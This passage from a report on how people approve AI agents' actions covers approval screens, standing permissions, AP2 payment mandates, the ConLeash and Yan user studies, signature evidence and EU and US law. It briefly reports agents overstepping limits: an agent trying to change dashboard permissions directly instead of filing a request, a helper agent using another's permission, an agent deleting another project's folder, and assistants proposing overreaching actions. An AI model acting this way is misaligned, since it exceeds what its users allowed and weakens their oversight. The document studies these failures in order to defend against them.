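Changing a prompt's appearance may slow habituation. Anderson and colleagues reported this effect for warnings in a 2015 brain-scanning study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. But a response in the brain doesn't show that people would notice a wrong account number.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Alhanahnah and Chadwick cite a large study in which people clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings but a quarter of Chrome's. The design of the warnings may explain part of the difference, but the two browsers may also attract different kinds of users.

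Alhanahnah and Chadwick proposed a small device that displays a payment's account number and amount and reads them aloud. In their trials, people accepted subtly altered payments less often with this device than with a display alone. The researchers acknowledge that the device isn't failsafe, because a customer who isn't listening can still press the accept button.

People will probably get used to random variety too, and moving buttons around could cause mistakes. It makes more sense to change the prompt when the consequences of the action change. Most practitioners already try to check deletions more carefully, and a distinctive screen would help them recognise one, much as coloured labels helped the wallet users. A red border on every routine request would soon stop signalling anything unusual.

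A stronger measure makes the approver enter some of the details herself. Many German banks have used a handheld card reader called Sm@rt TAN-plus, into which the customer re-enters part of the payment. The reader computes a code from what she types. If the account number she entered differs from the one the bank received, the code doesn't match and the bank can cancel the payment. A typing mistake therefore stops the transfer, whereas a customer who only has to press an accept button can approve a wrong payment by overlooking the error.

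The drawback is that the customer has to enter the same details twice and copy them from the right place. If she takes the account number from an altered confirmation page instead of the invoice, her code will match the altered payment. Haupert and Gabert found that a savings bank in Nuremberg showed no payment details on this page to customers using one confirmation method, but showed full details to customers using either of two other methods. Leaving the details out prevents customers from copying them from that page.

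Asking a manager to type the amount in an agent's request is useful only if she has an independent source for it, such as a supplier's paper invoice, and there may not be one. If she types "480" because the screen says 480, she has copied the number without checking whether it is right.

Software compares exact values better than people do when it has both versions. Messaging apps can scan the code on the other person's screen and compare it automatically. In 2010, Alzomai and colleagues proposed that the customer's phone photograph the payment details on the computer screen and compare them with the bank's text message. In 60 attempts by 12 people, the phone read the details correctly 49 times. But if malicious software had also changed the screen, the phone would find a perfect match, just as Haupert and Gabert's participants did. Like the manager, the software needs an independent source.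 If it has one, it can check every digit and leave the manager to decide whether the refund is deserved.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi have proposed that approvers state their reasons before approving. In the shop, the manager might have to write "12 customers with broken kettles" before the button works. She would have to take in at least part of the request to write that. Software could then compare her number with the stored one, and a colleague could later review what she wrote.

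None of the studies above tested this, and there are reasons to doubt it would help. People can give reasons for a decision they have already made, and someone with 40 requests to clear will soon start pasting in a stock phrase. A sincere reason can also be wrong, like the one a language model gave for approving the email with the blind copy. The extra minute seems worth trying for occasional large decisions, but it would add to the fatigue of handling 80 requests in a busy afternoon.

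### The missing experiment

None of these studies showed people an agent's request and then changed it before they approved it. The bank customers checked payments they had entered themselves, and Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners to describe their habits. An approver who reads a request and returns after it has changed has a harder task, because she may not know there is anything to compare.

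A good experiment would use people who approve requests in their jobs and give them other work at the same time. Most requests would be harmless and stay the same. In a few, the payee, the total or the number of records would change after the participant first opened the request. Others would have trivial changes, such as a corrected phone number, so the researchers could count needless refusals as well as missed errors.

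Each participant would see one of several screens, chosen at random. One might replace the content silently, another might mark what had changed, and a third might disable the approval button until the participant had looked at the change. Running the study over several weeks would show whether the better screens keep working once people are used to them.

A study of how often people miss altered requests would have to be much larger than the studies with 15 and 25 people. If each participant saw one materially altered request, the researchers would need about 200 people per screen to reliably tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 10%. They should also record whether each participant had read the original version, since someone who never read it can hardly notice that it has changed. Afterwards, they could ask the participants who approved an altered request to describe what they had agreed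 to.

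## Can someone approve actions whose details are not yet known?

The shop's manager was away for almost four hours, and 12 customers had to wait for their money. She could have avoided the delay by giving the software standing permission that morning to refund any faulty order of up to 60 euros.

People grant standing permissions to save time, to avoid the fatigue of constant prompts, and because they may be absent when the agent needs to act. In one example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for at most $1,000. If the agent has to wake her up for approval first, the tickets may be gone.

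### Consent to a rule and consent to an act

The best argument that a standing permission is real consent is that the manager accepts a description of the actions, as she does with any other approval. "Refund faulty orders of up to 60 euros until Friday" is a complete proposition, and she can understand all of it, including that she won't see the individual orders. It can also count as authorisation in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, since she takes responsibility for refunds that the agent carries out. People do the same when they hire an accountant. If only case-by-case approval counted as consent, the manager would also lose a choice she may well want, which is to stop deciding each refund herself.

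The best argument against this kind of approval is that nobody asked the manager about the particular refund. If O'Neill is right that a person can consent to A without consenting to everything A entails, then consent to the rule doesn't amount to consent to each refund under it. One refund might go to a customer who has already claimed for five broken kettles this year, and the manager would have refused it if she had known. She can understand the limits perfectly and still have little idea which refunds they will allow.

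Both arguments seem partly right. The manager has agreed to let the agent choose within limits, so she can't complain about an ordinary refund just because she never saw it. But her rule is weak evidence that she would accept the refund for the sixth kettle. On Dougherty's account of the scope of consent, that refund may fall outside her permission even though it satisfies every written limit. An agent should therefore ask in such a case.

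### Consent to research that nobody has planned yet

Medical researchers have the same problem with biobanks, which store blood and tissue for studies that may not begin for decades.

With specific consent, a donor agrees to the use of her samples in one described study, and researchers ask again before each new one. She knows what she is joining, but over 20 years donors move house, die or stop answering, so researchers can't get their consent to use the samples in new studies.

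With broad consent, a biobank donor agrees once to future studies within stated limits, and an ethics committee typically reviews each study. Critics object that nobody can give informed consent to a study that doesn't exist yet. Defenders reply that the donor is informed about the decision she is making, which is whether to leave later choices to the biobank and its committee.

Dynamic consent lets donors manage their consent over time through a website or app. A donor can see which studies use her samples, change her preferences, and choose which kinds of study require the biobank to ask her again. This gives her more control, but some donors will never log in, and the biobank then has to decide how to interpret their silence.

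The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, has included a form of broad consent since its 2018 revision. Researchers must describe the types of research, the samples or information they might use, the kinds of institution that might use them, and the period of use, which can be indefinite. The description must be detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the research that takes place.

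That test is also useful for an agent's permission. A reasonable person who read the manager's rule would expect it to cover a broken kettle, but might not expect it to cover the sixth. The committee's role is also worth copying. Someone other than the researcher compares each study with the limits, and someone other than the agent could likewise check whether each purchase fits the rule.

Dynamic consent is easier to offer in software than in a biobank, because the user already has the app. She could see what the agent has done under each permission and tighten the limits when something surprises her. But if she has to answer a question about every new kind of case, she loses much of the time the permission was meant to save.

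### The parts of a bounded permission

Suppose the manager lets the agent buy packaging for the shop. Her permission might have these parts:

| Part | The packaging permission | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Purchases only, in euros, delivered to the shop's own warehouse | Boxes going to another address |
| Fields free within a limit | Boxes or tape from either of two suppliers, up to 50 euros per order including delivery | One very large order |
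| Number of uses | 8 orders | A fault that makes the agent order again and again |
| Total | 250 euros | Small orders that add up |
| Expiry | The end of the month | Use of the permission after the shop's needs have changed |
| Revocation | The manager can cancel it, and the software checks for this before each order | Further orders after she changes her mind |

The permission should also name the agent that can use it. Otherwise another agent might act on it, as the helper agent did in Wang's tests of Claude Code.

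A permission can cover just one request. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an employee asks an agent to get her access to a company dashboard. Her confirmation lets the agent submit one request for viewing access to that dashboard. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and the request system accepts it only once. A different dashboard, or a higher level of access, requires a new confirmation.

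The article also describes a real test of an agent like this. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent was supposed to file a request, but it tried to change the permissions directly. The article recommends having the application itself refuse the change, whatever the agent's reasons. The packaging permission needs the same kind of enforcement, because the agent can ignore a spending limit that appears only in its instructions.

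### Many small purchases

Suppose the manager had set only the limit of 50 euros per order. The shop usually orders packaging about once a week and spends roughly 200 euros a month, so she expects the same this month. But the agent buys a few boxes whenever any size runs low, and by the end of the month it has spent 988 euros on 26 orders of 38 euros each. Software that checked each order separately would have passed all 26, because each was under the limit.

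If *p* is the limit per order, *n* the number of orders allowed and *B* the total budget, the most the agent can spend is the smaller of *n* × *p* and *B*. With only a limit per order, there is no maximum. Eight orders of up to 50 euros could cost 400 euros, but a total budget of 250 euros lowers the maximum to that amount. In the example, the agent would have stopped after six orders and 228 euros, because a seventh would have raised the total to 266. The limit on the number of orders is still useful because, without it, the agent could place a hundred orders of two euros each and stay within the budget.

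A total can fail in several ways:

- **Simultaneous orders.** The agent has spent 228 euros and submits two orders for 20 euros at the same moment. Each check finds that 248 is below 250, both orders go through, and the total reaches 268. The software has to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step.
- **Resets.** If the budget renews every month, the agent can spend 250 euros on the last evening of one month and 250 more the next morning.
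- **Several permissions.** Two agents with a 250-euro budget each can spend 500 euros between them.

Going by the wording of her rule, the manager consented to the 988 euros. But the shop's records showed what it normally spent, which was good evidence that she didn't mean to allow nearly five times as much. By the tenth order, the software had reason to ask her.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

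AP2 stores a user's permission in mandates, which are signed digital records. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that supply the card details and process the transaction. A digest links both mandates to the same purchase.

AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has separate procedures for users who are present and users who are absent. When the user is present, the agent assembles a basket and the merchant signs it. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, then shows her the final purchase. Her approval produces "closed" mandates that are valid only for that purchase, much like the payment codes under the EU's dynamic linking rules.

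If she will be absent, she approves "open" mandates that contain limits:

1. The agent drafts the limits and the trusted screen displays them. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. After she has left, the agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the final basket.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact basket with its own key. It sends them together with the user's open ones.
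4. The merchant checks the goods against the limits, and the company supplying the card details checks the payment. They must use ordinary code for this, and a limit that they don't recognise counts as a failed check.
5. If the merchant can't tell whether a limit has been met, it can return an error, and the user may then have to come back and approve the purchase herself.

The final purchase is therefore bound to exact content in both procedures, but in the second, the agent signs that content and the user has signed only the limits.

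The documentation defines limits on the amount of each payment, total budget, number and frequency of uses, dates, payees and cards. For goods, the user approves a list of acceptable items and a quantity. In one example, the agent may buy one pair of shoes in red or blue and one pair of socks, so a basket with both the red and the blue shoes fails.

Other wishes, such as "close to the main stage", are harder to express because they aren't items on a list. Somebody has to turn them into particular tickets or seating areas beforehand, or leave them to the agent's judgement. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet such a request may require the user to confirm it.

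AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in its documentation last an hour. That is too short for another of its examples, in which the agent waits for the price of a pair of shoes to drop below $100. For longer waits, the documentation recommends that the shopping agent notify the user and let her manage her active mandates. A user who no longer trusts the agent would want to cancel a mandate without going through it, but the specification doesn't cover how.

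Limits on repeated use also depend heavily on the agent. It must not use an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first was rejected or the user has allowed repeat purchases. The documentation assumes that an attacker may take over the language model, yet it makes the model-driven part of the agent responsible for not signing overlapping mandates. It mentions ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing, but only as one possible design. The payment companies are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates.

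Enforcing a budget requires a running total, which software that accepts AP2 mandates may not keep yet. According to Farigate's documentation, its gate for checking these mandates records budget and recurrence limits as evidence but does not yet enforce them, though enforcement is planned. Unless another company in the chain tracks the total, 26 small orders could each pass such a gate even if together they exceed a 250-euro budget.

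The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit per payment as a whole number of cents, but one example gives it as 100.50. It doesn't state a unit for the budget, and the example budget is 1000.00. A developer who mistook cents for euros could raise the manager's limits a hundredfold.

### Turning one approval into a reusable boundary

Much of what agents do, unlike making payments, involves no amount or payee. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a system for agents that use MCP tools such as file search and email. Many such agents offer the choices "Allow once" and "Always allow". If a user chooses "Always allow" for a file search because the agent needs a price list, the agent can later search her whole home folder without asking.

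ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (reads, writes, deletes or runs something). Writing these as *i*, *o*, *t* and *E*, a new call falls within an approved boundary if

*i* ⊑ *i′*, *o* ⊑ *o′*, *t* ⊆ *t′* and *E* ⊆ *E′*,

where the marks denote the approved values. The symbol ⊑ means "no broader than" and ⊆ means "contained in". All four conditions must hold. A search of one file is no broader than a search of its folder, so permission for the folder covers it. Permission to read doesn't cover deletion, because deletion isn't among the approved effects.

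When a call falls outside every boundary, ConLeash prompts the user to choose from several scopes based on that call. For the price list, the options might be the current file and the sales folder. If she picks the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the home folder triggers a new one. She can also set absolute rules in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. These rules override her approvals. ConLeash tracks sensitive data even when the agent changes its form, so the agent can't avoid the rule by compressing a file before emailing it.

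ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps in a test on 984 sequences of tool calls. However, a language model generated these sequences, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating their own consent process. A test on 50 real sessions from six developers is more informative. Those sessions contained 1,435 calls, of which 291 went beyond what the user had approved earlier.

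| Approval method | Boundary crossings detected |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool or server | 0 of 291 |
| Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews each call | 6 of 291 |
| ConLeash | 278 of 291 |

This comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to label the crossings. They acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose. It looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and most of these crossings were ordinary operations in an unexpected place. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed it because deleting a local file is routine.

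Li and colleagues also had 16 people complete tasks with ConLeash and with ordinary prompts. Participants granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash's permissions were narrower, so the higher figure doesn't mean participants were more careless. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. The study doesn't show whether ConLeash would prevent more harm in everyday use.

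ConLeash relies on a language model to classify each call, so it can misclassify some. Classification also takes 4.69 seconds per call, though the researchers expect that preparing the classifications in advance would remove nearly all of the delay. ConLeash can't express time limits such as "allow for today". Its four properties don't include a running total either, so it would need another mechanism to enforce the packaging budget.

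### An experiment with rules that people wrote themselves

ConLeash builds permissions from actual requests. A user could also set general rules before the agent starts. In August 2026, Yan tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026).

Everyone supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, which involved email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan calls these seven "overreach". Participants used one of three systems:

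- **Case by case.** They decided on every action.
- **Automated review.** A language model had judged each action in advance. It allowed eight of the necessary ones and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant.
- **Standing rules.** Participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

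| | Case by case | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching requests approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

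Careless "allow" rules explain few of the overreaching actions. Only 10 of the 140 rules were "allow", while 114 were "ask" and 16 were "never". Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under the rules, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically.

The approval rates in the last row of the table exclude people who had chosen "never", because they didn't see those requests. The remaining participants may therefore have been more permissive from the start. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even counting everything that "never" rules blocked, about 60% of the overreaching actions ran with standing rules, compared with 40% when people decided case by case.

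Yan interprets the result as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. "Ask" settles nothing in advance, though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". The categories were also broad. A "never" rule for deletion would have blocked the overreaching deletion of an old timesheet, but also the removal of a duplicate that the task required. Breadth can't be the full explanation, because 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for private information, where both actions were overreach. However, participants couldn't have known that both were overreach when they set the rule.

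It is unclear why people approved more once they had written rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. Fewer prompts alone can't explain the difference, since people with automated review saw about as few and approved less. Participants reported feeling in control with all three systems, so a user's sense of control is weak evidence of how much overreach she will stop.

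"Overreach" also means going beyond the assigned task, which can be welcome. With case-by-case approval, 30 of 34 people agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been pleased that it offered. This explains other approvals less well. Before the task, people who later wrote rules had said that the assistant should never do certain things, but when it asked to do them, they agreed in 24 of 56 cases. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or not have been paying much attention.

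Participants took about 11 minutes on average to finish the study, including the questionnaires, and none of their own money or messages were at risk. People might refuse a lounge pass more often if they had to pay for it, and over several months they might learn to write better rules. The three systems differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but they don't account for the gap between that group and case-by-case approval, which was 25.0 points among the 94 people originally assigned.

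Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and proposing a narrower rule after several similar approvals. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to the same person could allow messages to that person only. ConLeash does something similar. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because they involved different people and tasks. Still, people may find it easier to commit to a narrow rule based on a request they are currently reviewing than to a general rule about deletion or spending.

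### Refunds for unexpected amounts

Even well-chosen limits will sometimes permit a payment that the user didn't expect. European law offers a remedy for some of these payments. Article 76 of EU Directive 2015/2366, which the new Payment Services Regulation will eventually replace, entitles a payer to a refund of a payment she authorised if two conditions hold:

- The authorisation didn't specify the exact amount.
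- The amount was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her previous spending pattern, her contract with the bank and the circumstances.

The rule applies to payments started by the payee or made through it, such as card payments in a shop. For example, a customer who has left her card details with a car hire firm might expect a charge of 40 euros for fuel but be charged 900. She has eight weeks to ask for a refund, and the bank can require her to prove that both conditions are met. If she does, she gets back the full amount, not only the unexpected part.

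The second condition resembles Dougherty's account of consent because it relies on evidence of what the payer would have accepted, not only on the wording of her authorisation. The directive still treats the payment as authorised, but it gives her a way to recover the money without claiming that she never agreed.

It is unclear how this applies to an agent's purchases. A user who signs an open AP2 mandate hasn't specified an exact amount, which seems to meet the first condition. But her agent later signs a closed mandate with the exact amount, and a bank could argue that the agent signed it on her behalf.

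The rule also fits the packaging orders poorly, because it concerns the amount of a payment. 38 euros is a normal price for a box order, but the manager didn't expect 26 orders. Banks can also exclude Article 76 in their contracts with business customers, so the shop might have no claim. A total budget of 250 euros would have protected the shop much better.

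## What does an approval record prove afterwards?

Suppose the shop's owner finds the 31 refunds a week later and asks who allowed them. The log has one entry, "Refund orders flagged faulty, approved 13:55", next to the manager's name. The manager says she approved 12 refunds and never agreed to the rest. The entry is consistent with her account, because "approved" could mean any of six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

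| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used the manager's account | A login record | A colleague may have used her unlocked computer |
| A living person was present | A touch on the device, or a face scan with a check against photos and recordings | It may have been somebody else |
| Her key signed this data | A signature that matches her public key, and proof that the key is hers | Her screen may have shown something different |
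| The software displayed a particular screen | A copy of the content, confirmed by software that the agent can't alter | She may not have read it |
| She understood it | Her own account, what she opened and for how long, any reason she wrote | Nobody can observe understanding directly |
| The executed action matched | A comparison with the approved request, and confirmation from the payment company | The request may have matched while its effect grew |

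Someone who denies approving anything is disputing which account was used, who used it, or whose key signed the approval. The manager accepts the record on all three points. She disputes what the screen showed, whether she understood it, and whether the action matched what she approved, so a stronger login wouldn't have helped settle her complaint.

### Presence and intent

*Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, is the W3C standard that lets websites use passkeys. Its third version became a formal recommendation on 25 August 2026. According to its introduction, a passkey's response proves "the presence and consent" of the user who registered the passkey.

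Presence means only that somebody interacted with the device, typically by touching it, as Gervais explains. User verification adds a PIN, a password or a biometric check, but the result doesn't show which one the person used. A colleague who knew the manager's PIN could therefore pass. Verification can also be optional. W3C's sample code for registering a passkey uses the default setting, which requests verification only if possible. A shop that wants this evidence has to require verification and check for it in every response.

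"Consent" is also narrower than it sounds. In W3C's example of a login, the device shows the user her accounts and the website that is asking, then takes a fingerprint or a similar gesture. She agrees to use her passkey on that site, and sees nothing about a refund during the procedure.

Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the guideline SP 800-63B-4, a login process demonstrates "authentication intent" if the person has to respond explicitly to each request. This makes it harder for malicious software to use her device without her knowledge. A face scan isn't always enough, because a phone's front camera can capture her face while she is reading the news. In that case, NIST requires a deliberate act such as tapping a button. Gervais adds that even this shows only that she intended to authenticate, not that she approved a specific business action.

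NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask a person to compare two codes and then tap to approve. People may tap without comparing, sometimes to stop a stream of requests. They now have to transfer a code from one device to the other, which is better evidence that they took part. But the code is random, so a record that the manager copied it correctly would not show how many refunds she thought she was approving.

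### Why a signature doesn't show what was on the screen

A website gets a signature from a passkey by sending the device a challenge, which for a login is a random value. An approval system can instead send a digest of the action request, and the device signs it in the same way. The device can't turn the digest back into a list of refunds, and many security keys have no screen to show the list on. W3C leaves any prompts for such devices to the computer or phone they work with.

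The manager's signature on a request for 31 refunds is valid whether the page displayed all 31 or only 12, and an investigator who has only the signature can't tell which. This is why the proof for ASU has to assume that the approval page shows exactly what the approver is signing.

The web standards have a partial remedy for payments. Verbücheln (2025), in *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a talk on the subject, lists the problems with using plain WebAuthn. Users don't know in detail what they are confirming, the standard has no fields for a transaction, and a response meant for a login could be mistaken for a payment confirmation. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (SPC) is an attempt to produce cryptographic evidence that the user confirmed the transaction details. It works in four steps:

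1. The merchant's website passes the payment details to the browser.
2. The browser displays them in a window of its own, so the merchant's page doesn't control how they look.
3. The customer confirms, and her passkey signs data that includes the details.
4. The bank checks that the signed details match the payment it expects. This catches a merchant who gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser, a case that, as Gervais notes, the specification considers.

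The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkey standards, describes SPC as an extension to WebAuthn. A merchant can use SPC with a passkey that the customer created at her bank, so she doesn't need a new one for every merchant.

SPC gives the bank evidence of what the screen showed, which an ordinary signature doesn't. The bank can verify that the signed data contains the payment terms, and it has good reason to believe that a properly working browser displayed them. But the customer may have confirmed without reading them, so W3C claimed too much in a 2023 announcement when it said the bank can validate that the user "has consented to the terms of the payment".

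SPC is also still a draft, and in 2023 only Chrome and Edge supported it. Its fields describe a payment by a customer, so the shop couldn't use it unchanged for a list of refunds, let alone for an email with attachments.

### A record that could settle the dispute

The manager's dispute is easy to resolve if the software kept the right facts. A useful record of the refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
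|---|---|
| Action request | "Refund all orders flagged faulty", stored as a search, with its digest |
| Rules in force | Refund policy, version 8 |
| Displayed content | 12 order numbers and amounts, 480 euros in total, on version 3 of the approval screen. No mention of a second search |
| Times | Search run at 10:00, page opened at 13:53, approved at 13:55, execution started at 14:00 |
| Expiry | Approval valid until 14:10 |
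| Approver | The manager's account and key, with user verification |
| Type of approval | New decision, not a standing permission |
| Check before execution | Digest of the request matched. Order list not compared |
| Outcome | 31 refunds, 1,310 euros, with the payment company's reference for each |

The owner could see within a minute that 19 of the orders had never appeared on the manager's screen. She could also see that the software had paid them anyway because it compared only the request, not the order list.

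The record has to include a saved copy of the displayed content. A link back to the approval page might show today's faulty orders, or last week's orders in a new layout. If part of the page was hidden behind a button, the record should also show whether the manager opened that part, because a long list she never expanded is poor evidence that she saw a particular order.

The time she opened the page matters because it limits how long she could have spent reading. Two minutes is plenty for 12 refunds. Approving them after two seconds would suggest that she hadn't read them. A gap of two hours wouldn't prove that she had, because she might have been away from her desk.

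Gervais warns against labelling an action "human-approved" when it ran under an earlier delegation. Either kind of authorization can be legitimate, but someone who wrote a rule in March didn't look at an order in October. For an action that ran under a rule, the record should identify the rule and the person who approved it. The log should also include requests that somebody refused or nobody answered, and it should list an outcome as "unknown" if the payment company's reply got lost.

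### Authorization receipts

The shop controls its own log, so an outsider might suspect that somebody edited it after the complaint. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a record that outsiders can check without relying on the company that made it.

The approver's key signs a digest of the action together with the policy version, the service that may accept the approval, a nonce, and the issue and expiry times. Once the executing system has used up the approval, the software adds a record of that use and a proof that the receipt is in a signed log. Anyone with the right public keys can later verify all this offline. In the draft's example of a $2.4 million transfer, the software issues the request at 17:21:05, the approver signs at 17:24:40, and the system uses the approval 22 seconds later, before it expires at 17:36:05. Approvers also sign refusals,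 so nobody can pass off a refusal as a missing answer.

A receipt can also carry a digest of what the approval software displayed. Up to version 9, the draft claimed that the basic receipt proved the display was accurate. Another developer pointed out that nobody could verify this later unless the evidence covered the displayed text. Schrock then withdrew the claim and added an optional check. Even a successful check doesn't prove that the text appeared on the screen or that anybody understood it.

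Several other problems remain in a dispute:

- **Whose key is it?** A receipt shows that a key registered under the manager's name signed. If the company that runs the approval software also controls the list of keys, it could register its own key under her name. Schrock wants the manager's organisation to control the list, or a second party to confirm each entry.
- **Who could have made the signature?** Some older systems sign on the approver's behalf after she logs in. Schrock treats such receipts as the operator's statement, not as the approver's signature. A code computed with a shared secret, like the token in Wang's tests, has a similar weakness, because anyone able to check it could also have produced it.
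- **When did she sign?** A thief with the manager's key can sign a request today and date it last week. Only an independent record of the time, such as an earlier signed copy of the log, can show that a signature existed before the theft.
- **Did the action happen?** The receipt records that the system used up the approval. It doesn't prove that the money moved, so the shop still needs the payment company's records.

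The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Version 12 dates from August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF's status page listed version 11, published on 9 August, as Schrock's individual draft and showed that it wasn't assigned to any stream leading to publication. The draft's "Standards Track" label is the status Schrock intends for it.

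The software is also unfinished. Schrock acknowledges that the reference program still lacks three of the required mechanisms, including lower trust for key lists that only the operator has signed. His company develops the system, so outside tests would be stronger evidence than its own. One separately written checker passed 164 test cases in July 2026, but they came from a smaller, earlier set.

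### Detailed records and privacy

A record good enough to settle a dispute also contains a lot of personal information. The refund record identifies 31 customers, what they bought and where they bank. It also shows how long the manager spent reading. The agent's explanation can be even more sensitive. Schrock warns that text an agent writes during a task may put internal findings or fragments of prompts into records that are meant to last for years and travel between organisations. He recommends recording the reason as a code, such as "amount too large", wherever that is enough.

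Replacing private values with digests helps protect them only if the software first mixes in a random value, called a salt. Without a salt, somebody could guess the contents. For example, there are only 10,000 possible refunds between 1 cent and 100 euros, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. A long secret salt prevents this, and the shop can still prove the amount later by revealing the amount and the salt.

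Some data doesn't need to be in the record. Gervais notes that a phone can check a fingerprint itself, so the shop can keep the result without receiving the print.

The shop also has to decide when to delete the displayed content. If it keeps only a digest, it can check whether someone else's copy is genuine, but it can't reconstruct what the manager saw. EU payment law gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so that seems a reasonable minimum for keeping payment records. After that, the shop might keep the totals and delete the names.

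Reading times raise a different concern because they let an employer monitor staff. Schrock recommends looking at the distribution of signing times to find approvals given without review. An employer could do this for whole teams and open one person's record only when it is disputed. This would reveal less about individual habits, such as a manager clicking through approvals late in the afternoon, but that seems acceptable.

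### Who has to prove what

Under Article 72 of the EU's payment services directive (Directive 2015/2366), if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical breakdown or other fault in its service affected it. Even then, the recorded use of a payment instrument, such as a card or a banking app, is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or that she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The bank needs supporting evidence to prove fraud or gross negligence.

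"Not necessarily" leaves room for judgement. A log may be convincing if the customer has paid the same landlord every month for three years, but much less convincing for a first payment to an unknown account at 3 a.m. The rule may not apply to the shop, because banks can exclude it in contracts with business customers. They can also exclude the refund right in Article 76.

US law deals more directly with mistakes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Section 10 covers two situations:

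- **A change in transmission.** Suppose the shop and a supplier agree to compare digests of every order. The shop does so, but the supplier skips the check, and an order for 50 boxes arrives as 500. If the check would have caught the change, the shop can avoid the effect of the altered order.
- **A person's error in dealing with someone else's automated system.** Suppose a customer types 11 kettles instead of 1 and the shop's software gives her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She can avoid the order if she promptly reports the error once she learns of it, takes reasonable steps to return the kettles, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right by contract.

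If neither rule applies, the outcome depends on the contract and other law, including the ordinary law of mistake. This would probably happen if the shop's own agent ordered 500 boxes by itself, because the second rule protects a person who makes an error, not a business whose software makes one.

If the shop adds a confirmation page that displays "11 kettles", the customer has had a chance to correct her mistake and can no longer use the second rule to undo the order. That is fair if the page is clear. If the quantity is hidden or wrong, she could reasonably argue that the page gave her no real chance to correct her mistake. The saved copy of the page would then be the most important evidence.

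Neither law settles a dispute between the manager and her employer, since one covers customers and payment providers and the other covers parties to a transaction. But Article 72 suggests a sensible principle for the shop. Because the shop controls the software and the logs, it should have to show more than a click from the manager's account before holding her responsible for a refund.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

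Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

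These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that refunds kettles is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that rejects job applicants would.

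A log full of approvals would be weak evidence of compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It shows that someone could approve actions, but the article also requires that the person be able to understand and override the system. For certain systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, it generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters at least as much as the number of people, because approvers can share the same misunderstanding, as all three did for Citibank's Revlon transfer.

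### Do approval steps shift the blame?

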